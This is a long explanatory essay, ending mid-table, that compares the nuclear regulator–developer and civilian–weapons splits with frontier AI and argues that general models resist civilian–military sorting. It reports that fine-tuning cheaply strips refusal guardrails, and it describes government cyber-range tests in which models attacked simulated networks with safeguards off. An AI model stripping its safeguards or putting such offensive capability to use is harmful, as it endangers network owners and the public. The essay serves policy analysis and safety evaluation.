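# Why frontier AI cannot be divided into civilian and weapons programs as nuclear work was

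## What did the United States split in 1974, and what kept reactors and bombs apart?

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run nuclear work in the United States. The AEC designed and built nuclear weapons, promoted nuclear power, and decided whether privately owned reactors were safe enough to operate. In 1974 Congress abolished it and divided its duties between two new agencies. Some people now offer this split as a template for governing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time.

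The 1974 Act created a regulator–developer split, which places the body that judges a technology's safety outside the body that builds or promotes it. The Act did not separate civilian from military work, and it left weapons with the developer, an agency that also worked on power reactors, solar heating and coal. An older civilian–weapons split kept peaceful and military work apart through separate materials, plants, secrecy rules and programs. That split rested on physics, ownership, secrecy and inspection.

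### One agency with three jobs

The US Army ran the wartime project that built the first atomic bombs. After the war, Congress debated whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy, and chose civilians in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. A five-member commission took over the Army's laboratories, plants and weapons on 1 January 1947. The law also made the government the sole owner of fissile material, such as uranium-235 and plutonium-239, which can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb or reactor. Private firms could not own reactors, so there was no private industry to regulate.

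Congress changed this in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let companies own reactors under a license from the AEC. A few months earlier, in his "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower had offered to share peaceful nuclear technology with other countries, and Congress wanted American companies to build power reactors at home. It told the AEC both to encourage the industry and to protect the public from it. From then on, the same five commissioners oversaw bomb production, spent public money on developing power reactors, and decided whether to license them.

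The AEC's regulatory work was much smaller than its development work. According to *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the Senate Committee on Government Operations' report on the reform bill, the Regulatory Division employed 1,400 people in an agency with 7,439 permanent staff. Its one laboratory was worth $1.7 million, while the AEC's technical facilities as a whole were worth $9.7 billion. The regulators' share of the money the AEC devoted to regulating and developing civilian reactors rose from 3.8 percent ($9 million of $239 million) in fiscal year 1969 to 14 percent ($54 million of $386 million) in fiscal year 1974, but the committee still called the division "weak and undernourished". Development also took up most of the commissioners' time, so a Director of Regulation handled day-to-day licensing and inspection on their behalf.

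By the early 1970s critics were openly saying that an agency could not both promote and regulate an industry. Environmental groups and lawyers for local citizens fought the AEC in licensing hearings and in the courts. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled against the AEC in the Calvert Cliffs case, which concerned its duty to weigh the environmental effects of nuclear projects. The groups' representatives told the Senate committee that they feared a pro-nuclear bias would survive any reorganization.

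The AEC's own staff supplied some of the most damaging evidence. In an internal study, they looked at how well private firms guarded their fairly small amounts of bomb-usable material, and judged the system "entirely inadequate" to stop thieves from taking the material and terrorists from making a bomb with it. One reason was that the Regulatory Division gave lower priority to its staff who worked on theft and sabotage than to those who worked on reactor safety. This is good evidence of neglect but weaker evidence of a conflict of interest, since the theft and sabotage staff lost out to other regulators and not to the promoters. The committee treated both problems together, and gave the new regulator more money as well as independence.

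The committee also expected the industry to grow enormously. In 1974 the country had 43 reactors, which produced 6 percent of its electricity. The AEC projected 1,000 reactors and 60 percent by 2000. Senators wrote the law with that forecast in mind, but the United States never had more than about 110 power reactors running at once.

### What the 1974 Act divided

The oil shortage, more than any worry about reactor safety, got the bill through. President Nixon proposed a reorganization of the energy agencies in 1971 and a revised one in June 1973, but Congress passed neither. The Arab oil embargo began in October 1973, and on 7 November Nixon asked Congress on national television to take up the energy research agency on its own, ahead of his larger plans. In the White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), the file of memos that went to President Gerald Ford before he signed, the Office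 of Management and Budget listed three main purposes in this order: combining scattered energy research in one agency, separating nuclear promotion from nuclear safety ("a reform long sought by many groups"), and creating a council to coordinate energy policy. It is hard to tell how soon Congress would have separated the regulator without an oil crisis.

The administration's original plan for the split would have changed little at the regulator. It would have renamed the AEC the Nuclear Energy Commission, kept the Regulatory Division as it was, and let the sitting commissioners stay on without a new Senate vote. The Senate committee wanted the regulator to have its own safety researchers so that it would not have to rely on the developer's experts, and Congress included a research office in the final law.

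Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. Two agencies replaced the AEC on 19 January 1975, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025), a joint history by the two successors' official historians. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, and the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) took over almost everything else.

The *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) declared it in the public interest to separate the AEC's licensing and regulatory functions from its other functions. It abolished the AEC and transferred all of its functions to the head of ERDA, except where the Act provided otherwise. The main exception was licensing and related regulation, which went to the NRC. The Act named the AEC's Division of Military Application, which managed the weapons program, and its Division of Naval Reactors among the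 parts that went to ERDA.

| Work the AEC had done | Agency responsible from January 1975 |
|---|---|
| Licensing and inspecting civilian reactors and the nuclear material that private firms held | NRC |
| Designing, testing and producing nuclear weapons | ERDA |
| Developing reactors for Navy ships | ERDA |
| Enriching uranium | ERDA |
| Developing new power reactors | ERDA |
| Overseeing safety at the weapons plants | ERDA |

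Congress gave the NRC authority over only a few of ERDA's own facilities, chiefly reactors that demonstrated a design for commercial use and certain storage sites for highly radioactive waste. For the rest, it stated that the NRC's powers did not limit ERDA's responsibility for the safety of its own sites. The split between regulator and developer therefore did not extend to the weapons plants, where ERDA judged the safety of its own work, as the AEC had.

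Counts of the staff differ slightly by date. In June 1974 the Senate committee expected 5,988 permanent AEC positions to go to ERDA, with staff from the Interior Department and the National Science Foundation bringing the total to 7,107. In October the Office of Management and Budget estimated 7,124 employees for ERDA and 1,900 for the NRC, which gave the regulator about a fifth of the two agencies' federal employees. *A History of the Energy Research and Development Administration* (Buck 1982), an official history, reports that 7,222 employees moved to ERDA. These counts exclude about 85,000 contractors who worked for the companies and universities that ran the AEC's laboratories and factories, and who went to ERDA along with the buildings.

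### Why weapons work stayed in a civilian agency

ERDA's stated mission was to find new sources of energy, but the Senate committee estimated that the AEC's largest program in fiscal year 1975 was military. By its estimate, weapons and other military development and production accounted for $1,542 million of the budget authority transferred from the AEC, compared with $1,453 million for civilian energy.

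Some in Congress were uneasy about giving ERDA the weapons work. They wanted to keep the bomb under civilian control, a concern that dated to 1946, but a civilian energy agency was an odd place for it, and the Defense Department was the only customer. As a safeguard, Congress required the President to choose an administrator from civilian life who had been out of the regular armed forces for at least two years, while the Director of Military Application below him had to be a serving general or admiral. Congress also ordered the administrator and the Secretary of Defense to study whether the military work should move to the Defense Department or another agency. When the White House asked for its view of the bill, the Defense Department raised no objection.

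The year-long study included an appendix on military programs that did not produce weapons, in which ERDA staff considered several ways to divide the naval reactor program. The Defense Department could have taken over buying reactor cores, running prototype reactors, or research and design. Or the whole program could have stayed in ERDA while the Defense Department paid for the Navy's share. The funding option made some sense, because a department whose weapons and reactors come out of another agency's budget has less reason to limit its orders.

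In January 1976 Robert Seamans, the first head of ERDA and a former Secretary of the Air Force, recommended that the weapons program stay in ERDA, with a budget separate from the energy budget. Buck gives two reasons. Seamans thought that dividing management and funding between agencies would weaken the weapons program, and he wanted to keep the weapons laboratories for the energy research they could do outside the nuclear field. His agency had a stake in the outcome, since it stood to lose a large part of its budget, and the account comes from a historian of the same government department. Still, both arguments assume that the same laboratories, staff and equipment were useful for both civilian and weapons work.

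When Congress created the Department of Energy in 1977, only one member asked whether a civilian energy agency should have the weapons program. The new department absorbed ERDA on 1 October 1977. According to Fehner and Holl (1994), it combined most of the government's energy programs with the design, construction and testing of nuclear weapons. The weapons laboratories still belong to the department.

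### What held the civilian–weapons line

If one agency ran both reactor and weapons work, something other than organizational structure had to keep them apart, most importantly the nuclear material.

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235. Nearly all of the rest is uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons and cannot sustain a chain reaction on its own. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3 to 5 percent, while weapons designers want around 90 percent. By international convention, uranium below 20 percent is low-enriched and uranium at or above 20 percent is highly enriched. Below about 5 or 6 percent, no amount of uranium metal can sustain the fast chain reaction that a bomb needs. A thief who stole ordinary reactor fuel, or a government that diverted it, could not make it explode like a bomb without an enrichment plant. The Senate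 Committee on Government Operations relied on this difference when it noted that most commercial reactors used fuel unsuitable for making bombs.

Plutonium is different because every commercial reactor makes it while running. Uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs a neutron and, after two radioactive decays, becomes plutonium-239. But the plutonium sits inside spent fuel that is intensely radioactive. Extracting it requires dissolving the fuel and separating the plutonium chemically behind heavy shielding, a step called reprocessing. Weapons producers take fuel out of the reactor after a short time because longer exposure builds up plutonium-240, an isotope that emits neutrons spontaneously and can set off the chain reaction too early. Power companies leave their fuel in for years, so their plutonium is worse for bombs, though not useless. In 1977 the United States government disclosed that it had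 successfully tested a weapon with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962.

The U.S. government owned all fissile material in the country until 1964, when Congress let private firms own it under license. The government kept ownership of the enrichment plants for decades longer. The Senate Committee on Government Operations described a "government-owned uranium enrichment program" that supplied the domestic market and much of the non-communist world. Anyone who wanted enriched fuel for a reactor had to buy enrichment from one of very few governments, which could attach conditions. A utility also needed licenses for its reactor and its fuel, and had to account for how much fuel it held.

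The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, came to supply the common standard that other countries needed. Its inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses. To decide how much missing material is serious, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity", the approximate amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive, after allowing for manufacturing losses. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For low-enriched uranium, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, because the material needs further enrichment first. At 4 percent enrichment, that is almost two tonnes of uranium.

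The IAEA also aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within about a month if the material is ready for use in a weapon, within three months if it is plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel, and within a year if it is low-enriched or natural uranium. These limits roughly follow how long a country would need to turn each material into a bomb. Inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements and use seals and cameras to check that nobody has moved anything between visits.

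These thresholds are conventions, and others have set them differently. The AEC conceded to the Senate committee that 20 kilograms of plutonium could give skilled terrorists a bomb that posed a credible threat. A witness put the amount at half that. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki held about 6 kilograms. The amount needed depends on the designer's skill, so no single weight separates safe from dangerous. But every estimate is in kilograms, a quantity that accountants can track.

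Separate plants made civilian and weapons work easier to tell apart. The United States made most of its weapons plutonium in special reactors at Hanford in Washington State and Savannah River in South Carolina, and it assembled warheads in factories that did no civilian work. Commercial power stations looked different, did a different job and ran on a different schedule, so an inspector would have had good reason to question a utility that unloaded its fuel after a few weeks.

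Secrecy law helped separate civilian from military nuclear knowledge, which physical barriers could not do. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a legal category called Restricted Data, which Congress kept in 1954. It covers the design and manufacture of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material, and the use of that material to produce energy, except for information the government has removed from the category. Unusually, such information is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even if no official has classified it. In the 1950s the government declassified a great deal about power reactors so that companies and foreign partners could build them, but kept weapon designs and much of enrichment technology secret.

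### Where the line gave way

The most serious weakness was in enrichment, because the same process makes both reactor fuel and bomb uranium. It runs for longer to make bomb uranium. The American plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Portsmouth in Ohio had all made enriched uranium for the weapons program. The government stopped producing highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1964, and the plants turned increasingly to making fuel for power stations.

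A calculation shows how close the two products are. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. If a plant turns F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, the effort is

P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f),

where p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, waste and feed, and V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x)). Suppose that the plant starts with natural uranium and its waste still contains 0.3 percent uranium-235. Then one kilogram of 90 percent uranium takes about 193 units of work. Now suppose that the plant first makes ordinary 4 percent reactor fuel. It needs about 27 kilograms of that fuel to yield the same kilogram of weapons uranium, and making the fuel takes about 143 units. Only 50 units remain, if the uranium left over from the later stage goes back into the plant as natural feed. About three quarters of the work is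 already complete when the uranium is still suitable only for a power station. At 20 percent enrichment, the upper limit for low-enriched uranium, the figure is about 92 percent.

Most of the effort in enriching uranium goes into removing uranium-238 while there is still a huge amount of it to process. So enrichment levels mark a real difference in what the material can do today, but a much smaller difference in how long a country with a plant would need to enrich it further. The American plants of 1974 used gaseous diffusion and were enormous and slow to switch to another product. Gas centrifuges, which European companies were then bringing into commercial use, are smaller and easier to rearrange, so keeping civilian and weapons work apart depends even more on inspectors who know what the machines are doing.

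Fuel and weapons material were also less distinct inside the United States than the two terms suggest. In June 1974 the Senate Committee on Government Operations put the plutonium and enriched uranium authorized in the licensed private sector at about one million pounds, about half of it weapons-grade. Industry planned to start using plutonium as common reactor fuel in 1977. General E. B. Giller, who ran the AEC's weapons programs, told the committee that some time after 1980 private industry would hold more plutonium than the government, even counting the plutonium in the government's weapons. The committee expected American reactors to produce 600,000 pounds of plutonium a year by 2000, or roughly 34,000 of the IAEA's significant quantities. That prediction failed along with the forecast of a thousand reactors, but it shows that the boundary between fuel and weapons material depended on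 which fuel cycle the industry chose.

Accounting also has limits in such a future. If a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and can measure the flow to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. A discrepancy of that size could come from honest measurement error or from an operator secretly diverting plutonium. Inspectors can reduce the problem with more frequent measurements, cameras and seals, but they cannot remove it by weighing alone.

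On 18 May 1974, while the reorganization bill was before the Senate committee, India exploded a nuclear device under the desert at Pokhran in Rajasthan. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor near Bombay, and India separated it in its own reprocessing plant. Canada had supplied the reactor in the 1950s, and the United States had supplied heavy water to slow its neutrons. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but IAEA inspectors did not monitor it. India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1970 agreement under which countries without nuclear weapons accept inspection of their nuclear material.

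The Indian government called the device a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and said that it had kept its promise. This position had some basis in 1974, because the United States had spent years studying nuclear explosives for digging canals and releasing natural gas. But the same device could also destroy a city, and Canada rejected the argument and ended its nuclear cooperation with India. The promise about purpose failed because the supplier and the buyer could disagree about what the purpose was. Nobody outside India also had the right to check the material as it moved from the reactor to the separation plant.

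Governments responded by tightening control over material and equipment. The main supplier countries began meeting in 1975 to agree on export rules, in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In October 1976 President Ford said that the United States had not had a monopoly on nuclear technology for nearly a decade, and called for international action to limit the spread of plutonium separation. In April 1977 President Jimmy Carter went further, indefinitely deferring the reprocessing of spent fuel from American civilian reactors and the commercial use of the breeder, a reactor that makes more plutonium than it consumes. Buck recounts that this major shift in policy forced ERDA to cancel its nuclear waste plans. The United States in effect gave up a branch of civilian nuclear power to keep the line between civilian and weapons work clearer.

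So the difference between reactors and bombs was one of degree. It depended on how much uranium-235 the material contained, how many kilograms there were, how many months of further work a bomb required, and who was monitoring it. The separation held fairly well when owners, license conditions and inspectors enforced it, but poorly when a supplier relied on a promise.

### The conditions behind each line

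Anyone who wants to copy either arrangement for another technology has to find the conditions that made it work, or find substitutes for them. The regulator–developer split of 1974 depended on these:

- One government agency did both jobs. Congress could divide it by statute, and could move staff, money and legal powers from one body to another without buying anything or persuading any company.
- The regulator had something definite to judge, usually a particular reactor at a particular site. The owner could not build or run it without a license.
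- The regulator could have experts and research money of its own, and a legal right to information from the developer and access to its facilities.

The civilian–weapons split depended on a longer list, and most of it concerns the material:

- A bomb needs kilograms of fissile material, and no amount of skill or knowledge can replace it. Someone who uses or steals it has that quantity and no more, because nobody can copy it.
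- Producing the material takes enrichment plants, or reactors together with reprocessing plants. These are expensive and hard to hide, and in 1974 few countries had them.
- Reactor fuel differs from weapons material in ways that an instrument can measure, such as enrichment, isotopes and weight.
- The government owned the material or licensed those who did, and it owned the enrichment plants outright.
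- A power reactor and a warhead are different objects. Separate plants, schedules and programs could make them, even when the same agency was in charge of both.
- Weapons designs were secret by law, and the people who knew them worked mostly in laboratories that the government controlled.
- Inspectors could count the material and have some hope of noticing a loss before anyone had finished a weapon.

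## Why can a general AI model not be sorted as civilian or military?

An inspector can measure the enrichment of a uranium sample and estimate how much more work would turn it into weapons material, but no comparable measurement shows how close a frontier model is to military use. Nearly all the work that makes a model useful to a bank or a software company also makes it useful to an army. The army adapts the model late in its development, and this takes few resources compared with the original training. Much of what the army adds is outside the model and consists of data, instructions, equipment and people with orders.

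### What each stage of building a model adds

A frontier model is a very large mathematical function. Its weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does, can run to hundreds of billions or more, and developers set them in stages.

In pre-training, the developer has the model repeatedly predict the next fragment of an enormous quantity of text, computer code and images, much of it from the internet. After each error, the training program adjusts the model's weights slightly. To predict well across chemistry textbooks, court judgments and computer programs, the model has to learn facts, grammar and some ways of reasoning. Any training collection this general includes military history and engineering manuals, but filtering them out would not produce a civilian model. Hickey (2024), who worked at OpenAI when he wrote *The GPT Dilemma*, points out that military strategy draws on long-term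 planning and strategic awareness, which businesses also want.

Post-training turns this raw predictor into something people can use. The developer trains the model further on examples of good answers, on people's judgments of which answer is better, and on tasks a computer can check, such as writing code that has to pass a test. The developer or a customer can also fine-tune the model, which means training it on a smaller, specialized set of data, and this is the first point at which something specifically military can enter. In one of Hickey's examples, a model can already recognize objects after pre-training, and fine-tuning on satellite and sensor data could let it pick out the movements of an adversary's missiles. The fine-tuning data is military, but the general ability to recognize objects came from pre-training, which the developer paid for with ordinary customers in mind.

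Developers also use post-training to make a model refuse certain requests, including help with weapons. These refusals are the closest thing a general model has to a civilian setting, but they can be removed. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note that fine-tuning removes common guardrails easily and cheaply. Anyone who holds the weights can do this. A company that keeps its weights private decides who may fine-tune the model and can monitor how customers use it, so its refusals are more reliable.

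Next the developer or a customer builds a system around the model by writing standing instructions for it and connecting it to tools, such as a search engine, a database or a program that runs code. In 2024 Hickey named two such systems being tested for battlefield assessment and planning, Scale AI's Donovan and Palantir's AIP. The connections can be entirely military, such as a link to a store of intelligence reports. But a shipping company that wants a model to read reports, query a database and draft a delivery plan needs much the same system as an army that wants to supply a brigade.

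Deployment determines who uses the system, on which computers and under what rules. A deployment can be entirely military, as when an officer on a classified network uses a model to choose targets. That use is military because of the officer and the network, not the model itself. According to Hickey, whether a system is civilian or military depends on who the user is.

### Distinguishability and integration

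Governments have managed to limit some technologies with both civilian and military uses but have failed with others. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe trace much of the difference to two variables.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell civilian from military use. It depends on whether the two versions look different, whether people develop and deploy them differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. Integration is how deeply a technology is built into both civilian and military activity. It is greater when the technology has more uses and when each additional use costs less.

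Low distinguishability makes cheating hard to detect, so verifying an agreement takes closer inspection. High integration makes that inspection dangerous to the country that accepts it. To check a ban on armed drones, for example, inspectors would have to enter civilian drone factories, because an armed drone can look like an unarmed one. Inside, they would also learn how the country would make its other military drones, where an enemy might strike production in a war, and what its companies know that foreign competitors do not. When a technology has low distinguishability and high integration, governments refuse the inspections they would need. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

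The idea was tested on 24 weapons technologies, some divided into periods, for 29 cases in all. Five cases fell in the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Of these, only biotechnology led to an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no means of verification.

Technologies can also become easier or harder to sort over time. In 1964 talks on freezing ballistic missile numbers failed, partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in underground silos while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known pads, and the United States stopped demanding inspections. Satellites became harder to sort. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to sabotage it, and in the late 1970s Soviet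 negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons collapsed. Civilian and military versions can therefore become easier to tell apart when countries build them differently, but rockets and missiles diverged because the two jobs had come to need different machines.

Nuclear technology scores low on distinguishability in this study. Klyman and Piliero take the more familiar view that there are "hard lines" between peaceful and military use, since power reactors can run without bomb-grade enrichment or plutonium separation. They overstate it when they add that neither process has a peaceful purpose, because American industry in 1974 was planning to burn separated plutonium as ordinary fuel. The two accounts mostly describe different things, since it is hard to tell what an enrichment plant produces from outside but much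 easier with a sample from inside. Governments could accept inspections because nuclear technology has few uses, so a visitor to an enrichment plant learns almost nothing about tanks, aircraft or the rest of the economy.

Vaynman and Volpe expect that any sign of military purpose in AI would be buried inside the software, and that the software would be everywhere. This is a forecast, and AI is not one of their 29 cases. They coded those cases themselves and deliberately left out technologies that only improve other weapons, which describes much of military AI. Their theory also concerns rival states, which could use inspections to collect targets. An American regulator inspecting an American company would not pose that threat, so AI's wide use is a smaller obstacle to domestic rules than to a treaty, though companies would still worry about trade secrets. The regulator would still struggle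 to tell civilian from military work, which is an obstacle to both domestic rules and a treaty.

### Where an observer could tell the difference

Hickey asked how distinguishability changes from raw inputs to deployment for foundation models, the broadly trained models that developers adapt to many tasks. His ratings are judgments rather than measurements.

| Factor | Component | How distinguishable, according to Hickey |
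|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Data | Low |
| Inputs | Algorithms | Very low |
| Inputs | Compute | Low to medium |
| Capabilities | Generality | Falls as models generalize better |
| Capabilities | Knowledge of particular fields | Falls as ability in key fields improves |
| Capabilities | Uncertainty about what a model can do | Falls as uncertainty grows |
| Use cases | Hardware | High |
| Use cases | Software | Medium |
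| Use cases | Information environment | Medium |
| Deployment | Specialization | Rises if civilian and military deployments are more specialized |
| Deployment | Spillover | Falls if civilian gains carry over into military ones |

Compute is the easiest input to monitor because chips are physical objects, but tracking them does not reveal their purpose, since the same kinds of chip are used in phones, games and finance. Data can indicate purpose, but mainly at the fine-tuning stage. Pre-training data is vast and general, whereas a small set of labelled sensor images reveals a good deal about the people who collected it. Algorithms are the hardest input to monitor because their broad principles are common knowledge, companies guard the details, and the finished weights fit into files small enough to copy or steal without much trace.

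Capabilities become harder to sort as models improve. The software in a self-driving car works in one narrow field, which limits the harm it can do elsewhere. A general model has no such limit, and even its developer cannot list everything it can do. Engineers can state a missile's range, but they have to discover a model's abilities by testing it, and may miss some.

The purpose of hardware is easier to judge, because weapons are specialized and an observer can watch someone build, test and move them. Hickey's example is the American Aegis missile defense system, whose older kind of machine learning can help stop short- and medium-range missiles but would do badly against longer-range ones. That limit let the United States show Russia what the system was for. In 2009 Vladimir Putin supported an American plan to deploy Aegis in the Black Sea, because it would do little against Russian missiles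 and so looked like a defense against Iran. AI could improve or worsen the information environment, meaning the mass of true and false reports that governments must sort through, because it makes evidence easier both to fake and to analyze.

Hickey borrows the idea of conversion cost to describe the last step, turning a civilian capability into a military one. This cost includes research on the military application, fitting the model to military equipment, testing it under military conditions and making it work with existing defense systems. Time also matters, because a slow conversion gives other countries longer to notice. The two uses are easier to tell apart when conversion costs more and takes longer.

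Hickey also proposes a conversion rate, which is the percentage rise in military capability divided by the percentage rise in civilian capability that caused it. If a new model does office work 20 percent better and military staff work 4 percent better, the rate is 0.2, and the two sectors are still fairly separate. At a rate near 1, every civilian advance would bring a military advance of about the same size. In July 2024 Hickey thought the rate was low, because models were too unreliable for most military jobs and armed forces had to test them and retrain staff.

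Nobody has a scale of military capability for measuring y, so the rate is more useful as a way of thinking than as a statistic. The rate also varies greatly between jobs. Fitting a model to a missile interceptor requires new hardware and years of trials, but a model may need almost no conversion for a military job that consists of working with software on a computer.

### Finding flaws in software

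Computer security is the clearest case. Most large programs contain mistakes, some of which let an outsider make the program do things its owner never intended. To find such a mistake before an attacker does, the program's maintainer has to read the code, work out what its writer took for granted, notice where that assumption fails, and confirm that the problem is real, because a false alarm wastes time and an unnecessary repair can break something else. An attacker takes all the same steps, but then keeps the flaw secret and exploits it instead of repairing it.

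A model that is good at the work attackers and maintainers share helps both, and removing that skill would hurt both. The overlap is even clearer at security firms, which are paid to break into their clients' networks and report how they did it, work that would be a crime without the client's permission.

Whether an activity is offensive or defensive is a separate question from whether it is military or civilian. Criminals carry out attacks, for example, and armies repair their own computers. Hickey argues that an observer has to settle whether an activity is military before asking whether it is offensive. An observer can't determine either from a model's skill with software flaws.

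The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has measured this skill in general-purpose commercial models. One of its tests, called The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from initial exploration to full control. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model works alone and can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

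In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. A month later AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer version kept the same name, so a test result can go out of date before the developer announces another model.

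The simulated company was an easy target, with no security staff or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The testers also gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it a way in, and that the test could not show how it would do against a well-defended one.

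In December AISI published results from Zero Energy, a harder simulation with stronger security and, in the institute's words, "no deliberately planted route to compromise" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, 2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A setup error had put the models further inside the network than the testers intended, the goal was narrow, and the network had automated protection but nobody responding to the attack. AISI still regards the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026), partly because the models did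 original research of a kind it had not seen before. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes both Astra models as general-purpose and notes that the testers ran them with safeguards off and gave them only an objective. The models already had the skill that the safeguards were restraining. Successful runs by GPT-6.2 Astra cost a median of $168. The range is an artificial network, so this figure doesn't show what a real operation would cost, but it suggests how little it can cost to convert a general-purpose model to military use when the work is entirely digital.

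It is less certain where the skill came from. If it grew out of general training, a developer could not avoid it without making the model worse at ordinary programming. AISI found that the length of security task that models could complete doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. Using figures from METR, a research non-profit, it calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering in general. Rival companies' models have reached similar levels of security skill at about the same time. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites sceptics who point out that GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of security benchmarks. This evidence fits the idea that security skill rises with programming skill, but it would also fit if every leading company trained its models on security exercises. Companies keep the details of their training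 secret, so outsiders cannot easily check.

Knowing whether a company deliberately trained a model to find software flaws is less useful than it seems for classifying the model as civilian or military. The company could truthfully say it did so to help people fix those flaws. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview alongside an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software. Deliberate training would show the company's intent, but attackers could still use the model.

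### Is AI "completely inseparable"?

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, calls civilian and military AI research and development "completely inseparable." He argues that governments cannot restrict military AI while permitting civilian AI because both use the same models, training methods and hardware. He considers this the decisive barrier to controlling AI and contrasts it with nuclear programs, where monitoring enrichment allows some verification. The paper is a consultant's preliminary draft, written with AI assistance, and its passage on inseparability does not test the claim against particular systems.

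The claim is about right for pre-training, general post-training and basic research. It fails for several other things that people also call AI.

Some narrow AI can be sorted as military. The software that guides an interceptor toward a missile, for example, has no civilian counterpart. Hickey notes that the models in drones also differ from those of frontier companies, because a drone has to navigate through space, cannot wait for an answer from a distant data center, and has little room for chips. The owner of such software can keep it in a weapons program, and a law can refer to it specifically. Outsiders may still struggle to tell which drones are military. Vaynman and Volpe put modern drones in the "dead zone" for arms control because the military and civilian versions are so similar. The category of clearly military software could also shrink if armed forces replace narrow programs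 with general models, which Hickey expects to be better at transferring skills from one kind of missile to another.

A model that a government has tuned on classified data is also separate in a practical sense. The agency trains a copy of a general model on, say, intelligence reports. The new weights may retain traces of those reports, so the agency has to guard the weights as it guards the documents. It can keep the copy on its own network and limit access to people with clearance, while the developer's commercial model stays unchanged. This protects the secrets, but the agency still relies on the company for gains in general ability, because it will want to start again from each better model the company builds.

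Weapons-design secrets can be kept out of general models. A model trained on public text has not seen a warhead design that never left a government laboratory, and nuclear secrecy law already forbids anyone to disclose it. A capable model might help a trained physicist work out part of such a design, but it could not supply the plutonium.

An owner can keep a classified model, a targeting program or a secret document apart from civilian work, but an outsider may not be able to tell that the owner has done so. The ratings by Hickey and by Vaynman and Volpe concern what an outsider can tell. A government can demand access to the companies and agencies it regulates and inspect their data, customers and networks, which a foreign government usually cannot do.

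Only some layers of an AI system can therefore be sorted as civilian or military. These are weapons hardware, narrow military software, classified data, model copies trained on that data, and the users and networks the model is deployed to. Pre-training, general skills such as programming and planning, and most of the research behind them cannot be sorted this way. Refusals and connections to tools are in between, because they separate the two uses only as long as someone trustworthy controls the weights.

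The layers of an AI system that can be separated into civilian and military mostly come after the expensive work. This is also partly true of uranium, but the owner of reactor fuel still needs an enrichment plant to make weapons material. The owner of a general model that can find software flaws can use it for attack or repair without building anything more.

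## Can chips, model weights or secrets mark the boundary that fissile material marked?

An outsider can't tell a general model's purpose by examining it, but a government might still control something its builder needs. Fissile material filled that role for nuclear weapons because every bomb needed it, it was scarce, it could be detected with instruments and measured in kilograms, and most reactors used a different grade than weapons did. Detection had limits because highly enriched uranium gives off little radiation and is fairly easy to shield.

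People have proposed five things that might mark the boundary for AI as fissile material did for nuclear work. One is compute, the computation used to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps.

| Candidate | Scarce? | Detectable? | Countable? | Needed for every powerful model? | Different grades for civilian and military use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
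| Fissile material (for bombs) | Yes | Yes, with instruments and access | Yes, in kilograms | Yes, for every bomb | Yes, though the difference is one of degree |
| Advanced chips | Yes, for now | Large clusters yes, small ones no | Yes, except for smuggled chips | Thousands to train one, a few to run it | No |
| Training compute | Yes, but a given ability needs less each year | Partly, from power use and heat | Yes, in FLOP, but the developer reports the figure | To train one, but not to copy one | No |
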